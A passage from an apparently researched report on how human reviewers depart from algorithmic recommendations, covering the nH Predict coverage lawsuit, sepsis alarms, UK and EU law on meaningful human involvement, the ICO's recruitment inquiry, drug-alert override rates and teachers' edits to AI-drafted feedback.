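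In 2026 the parties fought mainly over documents. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) opposed the families' demand for internal papers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota heard both sides on 11 February and issued its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) on 9 March. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the magistrate judge granted the families' requests in full or in part in six of seven categories.

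HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) lists what the plaintiffs may now look for: how the algorithm works, who developed it, what the developers wanted from it, and whether they meant it to replace physicians' judgement. The last item could matter a great deal, because a promise of savings from shorter stays in a design paper would be hard to reconcile with the description of nH Predict as a guide for families. Evidence in such a paper that the forecast was meant as a starting point for discussion would support the company.

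In *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff interprets the order as a sign that such lawsuits are gaining traction. The order suggests that insurers may have to disclose how their tools work, but it gives little indication of who will win, because the judge decided only that the documents were relevant enough to hand over and left the merits open.

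UnitedHealth told the court that it could not meet the original deadline of 30 March for handing over documents. Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reported a 30-day extension for tens of thousands of documents covering nearly a decade. The documents go first to the families' lawyers, so the public may not see the important ones unless somebody files them in court.

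In August the company asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to reconsider a price that a company has filed with a regulator. The defence challenges how the families calculate their loss, since they say that members paid too much for insurance that did not deliver what it promised. In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they objected that UnitedHealth could have raised the point when the case began. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September records that the court let the company add the defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The court had not yet decided whether the families could sue on behalf of a class. The evidence for the targets is therefore still press reporting based on internal papers, and the discipline is still an allegation.

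### A doctor's approval to ignore an alarm

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours, and many hospitals use software that raises an alarm when a patient's readings resemble those of earlier sepsis patients. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Bannon, 2023), a Wall Street Journal report, describes such an alarm going off for a patient of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. Beebe had worked with cancer patients for 15 years and was sure that he did not have sepsis. He had leukaemia, which can raise the white blood cell count as an infection does, and the software had not allowed for that.

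The hospital's rules required nurses to follow a set protocol after an alarm. Beebe could depart from it if a doctor approved, but she said she faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this exposed him to a small risk of infection and added to his bill. The alarm was false, as she had expected.

This is the best-documented case of its kind, but the only documentation is one nurse's account and a newspaper's summary of the rules, without the protocol itself. The nurse, Beebe, also represented her union at the hospital, and the union campaigns against this use of software. These facts do not make her account doubtful, but a hospital manager might describe the same rule as a safeguard.

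There is a good argument for the rule. Suppose that only one sepsis alarm in ten is real, that an unnecessary blood test does 1 unit of harm, and that a missed case of sepsis does 200. Testing all ten patients does 9 units of harm, and testing none does 200. A nurse who correctly thinks an alarm is probably false should still draw blood, unless she has good reason to put the chance of sepsis below about 1 in 200. Beebe may have been that sure, since she knew about the leukaemia. But a hospital can't easily tell a nurse with such knowledge from one who is tired of false alarms, and a quick conversation with a doctor is one way to check.

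The argument depends on the action prompted by the alarm being harmless. *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Matthew Perrone, Associated Press, 2025) describes a case in which it was not. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, had a new patient whom the computer flagged for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid at once. Hart found that the patient was on dialysis, which made the standard treatment dangerous because failing kidneys cannot clear that much fluid. He raised this with the supervising nurse, who told him to follow the protocol. The patient got a slow infusion instead only because a nearby doctor stepped in.

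Hart's story also shows how much the effect of an approval rule depends on who is available. His supervisor had the authority to agree with him but did not use it. The doctor used his, but only because he was close by. On a night shift with one doctor for several wards, the same rule could in practice leave staff no choice but to follow the alarm.

A union survey suggests that rules of this sort exist at more than two hospitals. Bannon reported that National Nurses United had surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and that 24 per cent said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against their patients' interests. Of those, 17 per cent said they could override it, 31 per cent said they could not, and 34 per cent said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The 24 per cent is only about 250 nurses, and a union's survey probably attracts those with complaints,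 so we can infer little about nurses in general. The answers do show that hospitals differ, and that many of these nurses believed they were not allowed to decide by themselves. Nurses who believe this will behave in much the same way whether or not it is true.

### Paperwork, targets and approval compared

| | IPIC | nH Predict | Sepsis alarm at UC Davis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of cost | Paperwork | Target | Approval |
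| What departing requires or risks | A ticked reason, and a written one if none on the list fits | A missed target and, allegedly, discipline | A doctor's agreement and, by the nurse's account, discipline if she is wrong |
| When the cost arises | At each rejection | After too many days over the forecast | At each departure, and again after a mistake |
| Standing of the evidence | The official guide proves the reason rule; its effect is in dispute | Press reports of internal papers; UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage | A nurse's account in a newspaper |

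The paperwork takes the same effort however much is at stake. A tick box will not deter an officer who thinks a recommendation would do someone serious harm, but it may deter one who has only a mild doubt. A comply-or-explain rule, which lets people depart from a recommendation only if they record a reason, can require much more than IPIC does. Dutch primary schools follow a stricter one when they advise pupils on secondary education. The recorded reasons may also help the employer by revealing a fault in the software. IPIC's list probably limits that benefit, because a tick beside a standard reason reveals less than a sentence would.

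A target works differently because the reasons for an override don't count. If the former naviHealth employees are right, a case manager with an excellent medical argument for four more days used up as much of her allowance as a colleague who had just been slow. She also felt the pressure before she opened a file, because she knew how many days she had left. A manager can enforce a target without reading any cases, so enforcement takes little work but doesn't separate good overrides from bad ones.

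The threshold model shows why this matters. Take the reviewer who loses 100 by a wrong decision, spends 20 on the effort of overriding and escapes half the blame if she follows the system. She overrides when she thinks the chance of error is above 0.80. Now add a penalty of 100 for overrides that turn out to be mistaken, as Beebe feared. Overriding then costs her

20 + (1 − p)(100 + 100),

and her threshold rises to 0.88. She has become more cautious, but she still overrides when she is nearly certain. A penalty for every override, right or wrong, has a more drastic effect because it adds to the effort k. Once k is larger than L(1 − s), which is 50 in this example, she accepts everything, including recommendations that she knows to be wrong. A strict target comes close to such a penalty for someone who has used up her margin.

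It is harder to say whether requiring approval discourages overriding, since approval can also protect the person who asks for it. A nurse whose doctor agrees with her no longer bears the blame alone, so a timid nurse might override more often under an approval rule than if she decided alone. Approval also brings a second person's knowledge to the case, which neither a form nor a target does. But the nurse has to interrupt a busy superior and risk looking foolish, and the superior may refuse without looking at the case. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, likewise need a supervisor's approval to depart from the tool's recommendation in some high-risk cases. How much such a rule discourages people probably depends more on how the superior reacted last time than on the rule's wording.

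### What staff do with the rules

Documents show what a rule demands but not how people respond to it. The Boston housing clerks Lipsky described, for example, found a way round their written rule. The IPIC guide would read the same whether officers rejected half of all recommendations or one in a thousand. Officers in a hurry may tick whichever reason comes first, and then the paperwork doesn't discourage them from overriding and the recorded reasons are worthless. Others may accept everything because they believe a manager is counting their rejections, even though the Home Office has no target.

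The cases that reach the public are also a biased sample. A campaign group suspected IPIC of rubber-stamping, families sued over nH Predict, and a union representative talked about the sepsis alarm. A system that staff override easily and often is unlikely to draw such attention, so these examples can't tell us how common it is for overriding to be heavily discouraged. There may be many milder systems, as well as harsher ones whose staff have signed confidentiality agreements.

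For IPIC, at least, the Home Office may already have part of the answer, because officers record each acceptance and rejection on screen and the guide's final lesson covers management reports. It could probably publish how many recommendations each office rejects and which reasons officers tick, without revealing the criteria it wants to keep from migrants.

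## What the law requires of a human reviewer, and what inspectors found in recruitment

In Britain and the European Union, people have extra legal rights when a computer makes an important decision about them without real human involvement. The 320 applicants whose files the recruiter never opened may therefore have rights that the other 80 lack. To apply these rules, an employer or regulator first has to establish who or what made each decision.

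### The British test

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The extra rights apply only if the decision is also significant, meaning it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

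Parliament added this wording in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and it took effect on 5 February 2026. A similar test with the same key phrase applies to police forces, under the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

The Act changed the consequences of the test more than the test itself. Under the old wording, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22 GDPR* reproduces, people had a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions of this kind, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Now, as the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) explains, an employer may automate such decisions if it tells the person about the decision, lets her comment on it and contest it, and has a human look at it if she asks. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. With Parliament's approval,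 ministers can also make regulations on which kinds of review count as meaningful.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO distinguishes a reviewer who can really influence the decision before it applies, and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it, from one who merely applies the system's outcome without considering whether it was appropriate. Many reviewers fit both descriptions. The recruiter could have changed any of the 320 rejections and knew enough to do so, but she didn't look at them. The ICO's examples show that such a review is not meaningful, so formal authority is not enough.

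The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), sets out five criteria for a human reviewer. She should examine the decision while she can still affect it, be able to influence the result, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should also have enough training to understand the system and its limits, and take into account the information behind the decision. The ICO wants her to do this for every person, not just in spot checks, because the decisions she doesn't check remain automated. The employer should keep a record of how she was involved.

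People who design the system do not count as reviewers, because they finish their work before any case arises. If Bovens and Zouridis were right about the Dutch grants office, this rule excludes the people who held most of the discretion. It still makes sense, because a designer can't notice that a particular applicant has been misjudged.

These criteria apply differently to the four ways of narrowing a choice. If a filter hides low scorers from the recruiter, nobody reviews them and the software decides alone. The software also decides alone when nobody looks at a default before the deadline. If a pupil starts on the software's proposed maths level on Monday and no teacher has considered it, that would probably be an automated decision, provided it was significant. The draft lists personalised learning among the things that can be significant. An ordered list meets the criteria only if the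 reviewer gives proper attention to the people at the bottom.

The five criteria are much less clear when reviewers can override the system but are discouraged by forms, targets or blame, which none of the criteria mention. A case manager who has read every file, understands the forecast and has the right to extend a patient's stay seems to meet them all, even if she expects to be disciplined for extending it. A regulator could argue that she has no real discretion, but the criteria alone don't establish that. Privacy International's complaint about IPIC may raise a similar question.

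The guidance still seems to be a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and the previous version stays available until the new one is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final version before the end of the year. But on 13 November, in its online advertising report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice is to follow, under regulations that came into force on 12 May (Burges Salmon, *Automated decision making*, 2026). The five criteria could therefore change, but the ICO will probably still reject token review, as it did under the old law.

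### The European Union's test, and scores that others rely on

The EU still restricts decisions made solely by automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this approach to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging human behaviour solely by automated processing. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR now covers any such decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the regulation's preamble gives recruitment without human intervention as an example. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities interpreted the article as a prohibition, which companies must follow whether or not anyone complains, and said that human involvement must be more than "a token review".

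The three exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. So an employer in France that wants software to reject applicants must first find an exception that applies, while one in England can usually go ahead if it has safeguards in place. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* confirms that the EU has not loosened its limits as Britain has.

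Often one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies scores to banks, which decide whether to lend. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the score can be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who uses it "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's decision counted, the agency could say that it had merely done a calculation, and the bank could say that an employee had decided. Rijo notes that the ruling brought credit agencies as well as lenders under Article 22.

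The ruling may matter to companies that sell recruitment software. If employers routinely turn down everyone with a low fit score, the seller is in much the same position as the credit agency. This is an argument by analogy, and a court could decide that the two cases differ. The ruling came after Brexit, so it does not bind British courts.

The two tests can give different answers about the same reviewer. Suppose a bank clerk studies every application for ten minutes and then always follows the score. She may satisfy the ICO's criteria, because she examined each case and could have changed the result. But the bank draws strongly on the score however carefully she reads, so the SCHUFA test is more likely to catch automation bias. It could also catch a clerk who follows the score because it is nearly always right. The profiling clause in Article 22A lets British regulators consider such reliance,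 but only as one factor among others.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions, for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported that Uber would appeal and said its policies include human reviews.

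So the regulator fined Uber for having no reviewer, and the fine gives little indication of how it would treat a careless one. The regulator had already addressed careless review in a draft from March 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the draft would require reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when a case warrants it. This goes further than the ICO's five criteria. A reviewer who accepts a recommendation she thinks is wrong, because an override would count against her, would not meet the draft's requirement.

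### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties for high-risk systems even when a person makes the final decision. These systems include software that scores job applicants or assesses pupils. Article 14 requires the company that builds such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Among other things, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

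An employer can't avoid these duties by adding a reviewer, because the duties assume there is one. They are the closest the law comes to regulating reviewers' working conditions. A school that gave a teacher the right to change a pupil's level but no time or training to do it would have trouble showing that it had met Article 26.

Neither article applies to recruitment or education yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include employment screening and education, according to a summary by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices.

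The rules will cover a recruitment tool already on the market before December 2027 only once its design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A public authority could therefore keep using an unchanged tool for more than two years after the rules start to apply to new ones.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which would tell companies in detail how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

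In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that the Act demands someone who can override the system, while the systems penalise anyone who does. She gives no measurements of such penalties, but the accounts from naviHealth and UC Davis describe the kind she means. Courts have not yet ruled on whether "authority" in Article 26 means freedom from such penalties or only a right to override the system.

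### What the ICO found among employers

The ICO's recruitment inquiry, published with the draft guidance on 31 March 2026, is the best evidence on how employers meet these tests. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the ICO dealt with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It also drew on research into public attitudes and its earlier audits of recruitment tool developers.

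Many of the employers used fit scores. The software scores a candidate's written answers or test results for qualities the recruiter has chosen to weight, such as being adaptable or resourceful. Employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand. Most therefore concluded that their tools only supported decisions.

The ICO disagreed. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when they received many applications. On its page about human involvement, the ICO concludes that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. In the executive summary of the full report, *Recruitment rewired*, it says more cautiously that many employers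 were probably doing so.

The cautious version fits the evidence better, because managers may have read the files even if their employer can't prove it. Data protection law puts the burden of proof on the employer, so the ICO was entitled to count missing proof against it. But a researcher estimating how often managers read files could not treat missing proof as evidence that they didn't.

The employers also took part voluntarily, as SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) confirms. A firm that knew its software was rejecting applicants without human review had good reason not to take part, which suggests that the problem is worse among employers who did not volunteer. But the ICO had set out to examine major employers and recruitment platforms, and large employers receive the most applications and so have the most reason to skim them. This may make the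 problem look more common than it is among employers generally, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

The ICO's *Key findings* describes its results as a snapshot. It names no employers or tools, and the inquiry did not study what happened to candidates, so it cannot show how many applicants were rejected unread or how many of them a careful manager would have invited. The ICO does cite a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. The practice is therefore probably common, but the figure depends on how respondents understood the question.

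### One manager, two kinds of decision

The ICO illustrates its finding with the example of a manager whose software marks each candidate green, amber or red. She can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, so they are solely automated decisions.

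Suppose there are 400 candidates for twelve interview places. The manager reads the answers of all 60 candidates rated green and 40 of those rated amber. She chooses her twelve from those 100 and rejects the other 300 on their colour rating.

| Candidates | Number | What the manager does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 60 | Reads and weighs the answers | The manager |
| Amber, opened | 40 | Reads and weighs the answers | The manager |
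| Amber, unopened | 100 | Rejects on the colour | The software |
| Red | 200 | Glances and rejects | The software |

The ICO's example does not classify the unopened amber candidates, but the same reasoning applies to them. People decided all twelve invitations and 88 of the 388 rejections, and the software decided the other 300. An employer that checked its process by examining only the files of people it hired would find careful human review every time.

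The 300 candidates whose files the manager didn't open were entitled to learn that the decision was automated, to contest it and to have a person review it. The 88 whose files she opened didn't have these rights, at least under these provisions, because a person had already considered them. Yet all 388 may have received the same email. Unless the manager recorded which files she opened, the employer can't tell afterwards which candidates had these rights. The simplest remedy would be to offer everyone the safeguards.

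The ICO would accept either solution if the employer applies it properly. In a contrasting example, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult their CVs, and then decides, which counts as meaningful involvement. The law firm Wiggin reads the report as requiring employers that rely on human review to apply it consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage.

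The draft guidance does not, however, treat applying a simple rule that a person set in advance as a decision by the system. Its example is a shop's software that refuses types of payment card the shop has chosen not to accept. By the same logic, software that rejects applicants for a driving job because they have no licence is probably not making a decision of its own. Software that judges from an applicant's answers that he is not resourceful is different, because it has evaluated him. The difficult cases lie between these two, such as a rule requiring three years' experience when the software has to decide whether a career break or voluntary work counts.

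A glance is also hard to define. An experienced manager may need only ten seconds to see that a candidate has applied for the wrong job. The ICO's test depends on whether she considered if the rejection was right. The time she took is at best a clue to that, so review is hard to measure.

### The attraction of a token reviewer

The law lets an employer either review every candidate properly or admit that the software decides and provide the safeguards. In the example, reading the remaining 300 files at four minutes each would take 20 hours. If the employer provided the safeguards instead, and one in 20 of the 300 candidates asked for a review, the 15 half-hour reviews would take seven and a half hours, plus the time spent informing everyone. The manager could glance at each file for five seconds and finish in 25 minutes, but it would be dishonest to call the result a human decision.

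The third option is unlawful if it means withholding the safeguards, because the rules still apply when the reviewer is only a token one. But it is hard to detect, because outsiders can't see whether managers read every file or just click through them.

The British reform has probably made employers less tempted to present automated rejections as human decisions. While the law largely prohibited automated rejections, employers who wanted them had a strong reason to do this. Now they can usually acknowledge the automation and provide safeguards. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, expects many employers with large numbers of applications to do so, because reviewing every applicant is so demanding. The temptation remains stronger in the EU, and in Britain when sensitive data plays a part in the decision.

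The ICO found that most employers believed a human was making the decision. This may have been an honest mistake, and there is no proof that employers add reviewers to escape the rules. But an employer that benefits from the mistake has little reason to investigate what its managers do.

Official statistics can repeat the same mistake. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of what the new guidance would cost and achieve, reports that only 1 per cent of British businesses handling digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that automated decisions are rare because many systems keep some human involvement. But its own recruitment inquiry had found that this label was often wrong.

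The same assessment cites a government survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its output, and 67 per cent said they checked it significantly. Many of the employers in the recruitment inquiry would presumably also have said they checked it, although their managers did so only by looking at the colours.

Much therefore depends on whether applicants use their rights, which is hard for them to do. The ICO found that most of the privacy information it reviewed was too vague to tell candidates how employers used automated decisions. In the EU, a Court of Justice ruling of February 2025 entitles people to an explanation of the procedure actually applied to them, and a company that claims trade secrecy must make its case to a regulator or court. But applicants have to ask for that explanation first, and a standard rejection email gives them no particular reason to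 suspect that nobody read their application.

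## Records of use: how often clinicians, teachers and caseworkers depart from the system

The ICO could not see whether hiring managers had read the files they rejected. Hospitals keep better records, because their prescribing software logs each warning it shows and what the doctor did next. Researchers have also collected teachers' edits to AI-written feedback and transcripts of child welfare meetings. These records show how often people depart from a system's output, but it is much harder to tell from them how free people were to do so.

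### Drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software checks the order against the patient's record. If it detects a possible problem, such as an allergy, poor kidney function or an interaction with another drug, it shows an alert, which in effect recommends changing the order. To override the alert, the doctor typically clicks past it and picks a reason, such as "will monitor", from a list. This takes a few seconds.

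Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined the available studies and calculated an average override rate of 79.8 per cent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. An earlier analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found an average of 90 per cent. The rates in those 16 studies differed far more than chance would explain, so neither average is a good guide to the rate at a particular hospital.

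Figures on how often people override a system depend on accurate logs. Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026) checked 57 logged overrides against patients' charts at a hospital in Hamilton, Canada, and all of them matched (*Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*).

Several research teams have checked whether doctors were right to override alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. In most of those that judged appropriateness, pharmacists or doctors reread the patients' charts and compared each override with published guidelines. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent overall, and from 0 to 95 per cent for drug-interaction alerts. Two intensive-care studies that began in the summer of 2016 reported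 0 and 82 per cent for these alerts. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so the spread probably comes from differences in the alerts and in the criteria for judging overrides.

One of the studies in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, covered several types of alert for outpatients between 2009 and 2011.

| Type of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Share of those overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
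|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. Someone looking only at the override rates could not have told that one kind of alert was working better than the other.

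A very high override rate can be reasonable if most alerts are irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that only 28 of 382 alerts reviewed at a hospital, or 7.3 per cent, were clinically relevant. The researchers chose the 20 medicines whose alerts doctors overrode most, so alerts in general were probably relevant more often. Still, a doctor who sees one of these alerts and knows nothing else about it should put the chance that it is wrong at about 93 per cent. In the threshold model, a reviewer who faced both paperwork and blame overrode once that chance exceeded 80 per cent, so this doctor would override before reading the alert. However, the model treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and a missed interaction can be much worse than a needless change of drug.

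The share of overrides that are appropriate can also be high for a careless doctor. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 alerts are relevant. A careful doctor reads them all, follows the 70 and overrides the other 930. A careless doctor reads none and overrides 930 at random. Because most alerts are irrelevant, about 865 of his overrides, or 93 per cent, are appropriate, but he follows only about five of the 70 relevant alerts.

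### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people see so many alerts, or so many irrelevant ones, that they stop giving any of them enough attention. Each false alarm takes time and makes the next one less believable, until dismissing them becomes a habit, as it had for the nurse who rejected every sepsis alarm by reflex. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 76 per cent of physicians found alerts helpful, but 81 per cent felt overwhelmed by the number and 55 per cent admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. When the researchers had about 13,000 of the less critical alerts a month removed, prescribing did not change significantly, which suggests that those alerts had been taking up doctors' time without affecting what they prescribed.

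Researchers mention alert fatigue far more often than they measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one had a working measure of alert fatigue, which was just the number of alerts, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues argue that a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue. If fatigue were the only cause, doctors would dismiss every type of alert about equally often. If they dismiss some types much more than others, they are still distinguishing between them, though perhaps badly. A hospital whose doctors underestimate the danger behind interaction alerts should explain it better rather than show fewer of these alerts, which might do harm.

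Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue by a lasting fall in the share of alerts that clinicians handle appropriately, compared with an earlier baseline. Nobody has tested the proposal yet. The measure would miss a hospital where doctors had ignored the alerts from the first day, because there would be no fall to detect.

The overrides in some logs suggest judgement rather than fatigue. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes cause them to break down certain painkillers slowly. Between 2020 and 2024, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 4 per cent in emergency care and 52 per cent in family and internal medicine.

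Nearly all the overrides, 845 of the 882, concerned patients who had taken such painkillers before. Among the remaining patients, doctors overrode only about 4 per cent of alerts. A doctor who knows that a patient has taken a drug without trouble has a reason to continue it that the alert may not reflect, so she isn't overriding the alert by reflex. She may still be mistaken, since harm from painkillers can build up slowly.

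An override may not mean that the doctor disagrees. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, the doctor promised to measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These doctors may only have postponed the decision, and the reasons they picked do not show whether they came back to it.

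Override rates for sepsis alerts are harder to summarise because no review seems to have pooled them. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* explains that designers tend to set these alerts to miss as few cases as possible, which produces many false alarms. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found the alerts accurate or informative.

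Clinicians may dismiss a sepsis alert even when it is correct. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* reports that they dismissed alerts when they disagreed with them, but also when they were already checking the patient for sepsis, were busy with urgent care or were not on the patient's main team. In the intensive care unit of an American children's hospital, sepsis alerts went off more than twice as often as was desirable, and often after staff had identified severe sepsis, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. Routine breathing treatments set off about 15 per cent of the alerts. The software also repeated an alert until the nurse had completed a second form in exactly the way its designers intended, so a nurse's single decision about one child could be logged as several dismissed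 alerts.

These clinicians could usually close the alert and carry on, but Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse in Sacramento, needed a doctor's approval to depart from the protocol that followed her alarm. Two hospitals could therefore record very different override rates even if their nurses had the same opinion of the software.

### Teachers who send the AI's draft

Clicking past an alert is easier than changing the order to follow it. A teacher who uses AI to draft feedback, however, has to rewrite the draft to depart from it, so accepting it is easier. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, studied 1,349 such drafts and the final messages that 117 teachers sent to their students. The teachers sent 77.8 per cent of the drafts unchanged.

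The teachers were using Tutoria, a platform for marking short written answers, in settings that included Brazilian high school chemistry and university computing. The teacher first reads the student's answer and marks it, or parts of it, as correct, partially correct or incorrect. She then presses a button, and a language model drafts feedback based on the question, the answer and her marks. She can send the draft as it is, edit it or replace it.

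The teacher decides whether the student was right, which is probably the most important judgement in marking, before the draft appears. The software then only proposes how to explain that decision. A teacher who sends every draft unchanged may still have assessed every answer herself, whereas an immigration officer who accepts every suggestion from IPIC has followed the software's choice of case and of action. The same 77.8 per cent would be far more worrying if Tutoria also proposed the marks.

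The teachers differed widely in how often they edited drafts. Of the 117, 57 never did, which is just under half, although the paper says more than half. Half the teachers changed fewer than 6 per cent of their drafts, while the most active tenth changed roughly two-thirds.

Part of this variation may be chance. The teachers handled 11.5 drafts each on average, with a standard deviation of 39.6, so most must have handled only a few drafts while a small number handled many. A teacher who would change one draft in five on average has a 41 per cent chance of leaving all four unchanged if given four drafts. Some of the 57 might therefore have edited a draft if they had used the platform for longer.

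When teachers edited drafts, they mostly shortened them, from an average of 48 words to 41. The drafts they left alone averaged 42. They were more likely to change drafts with long explanations than drafts that mainly told the student what was right or wrong. It is unclear whether the shortening helped students, since a shorter message is easier to read but may leave out what a student needed to understand.

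Some edits corrected the software or added information it could not have had. One teacher replaced a draft congratulating a student with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Another teacher kept the praise but added a warning about plagiarism. Borchers and colleagues also trained models to predict from a draft's wording whether a teacher would change it. The best model scored 0.75 on the same scale as the pretrial risk tools. Much of the decision therefore depended on something other than the text.

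Borchers and colleagues warn against treating acceptance as agreement or trust, because a teacher may send a draft she dislikes when she has no time to improve it. The data come partly from controlled studies, in which teachers may have been more careful than usual. The drafts came from GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old models. Teachers might change fewer drafts from a better model, but that would not show whether they had become less free to change them.

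### Planning lessons with a recommendation tool

*The role of teacher-AI collaboration in curriculum adaptivity*, by De Mooij, Vermeire and colleagues, describes a Dutch trial of a tool for planning maths lessons in primary schools. The tool recommends how many lessons to spend on each topic, what order to teach them in, and how much repetition different groups of pupils need, but teachers keep control of the plan. In the first cycle, four expert teachers kept weekly diaries for about three months, gave two interviews each and thought aloud while they planned.

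The teachers' trust in the recommendations rose, most of all among those who had started with little. Most eventually reported slightly less work. Some expected to check the tool less as they trusted it more, which fits Kasneci and Kasneci's hypothesis that each satisfactory use increases reliance a little. Others kept checking. Two teachers said the tool now selected the pupils who needed repetition, but they still compared its selection with their own. One explained, "In the end, I'm responsible for their learning process".

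Four experts' diaries cannot show how teachers in general would behave. Rising trust isn't necessarily a problem, since the recommendations may have justified it. De Mooij and colleagues had not yet analysed the log data on which recommendations the teachers adopted, so we know how the teachers felt about the tool but not how often they departed from it.

The researchers used a scale by Inge Molenaar, who also worked on the trial, to describe how the teachers differed. She adapted it from the car industry's levels of self-driving and set it out in the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021).

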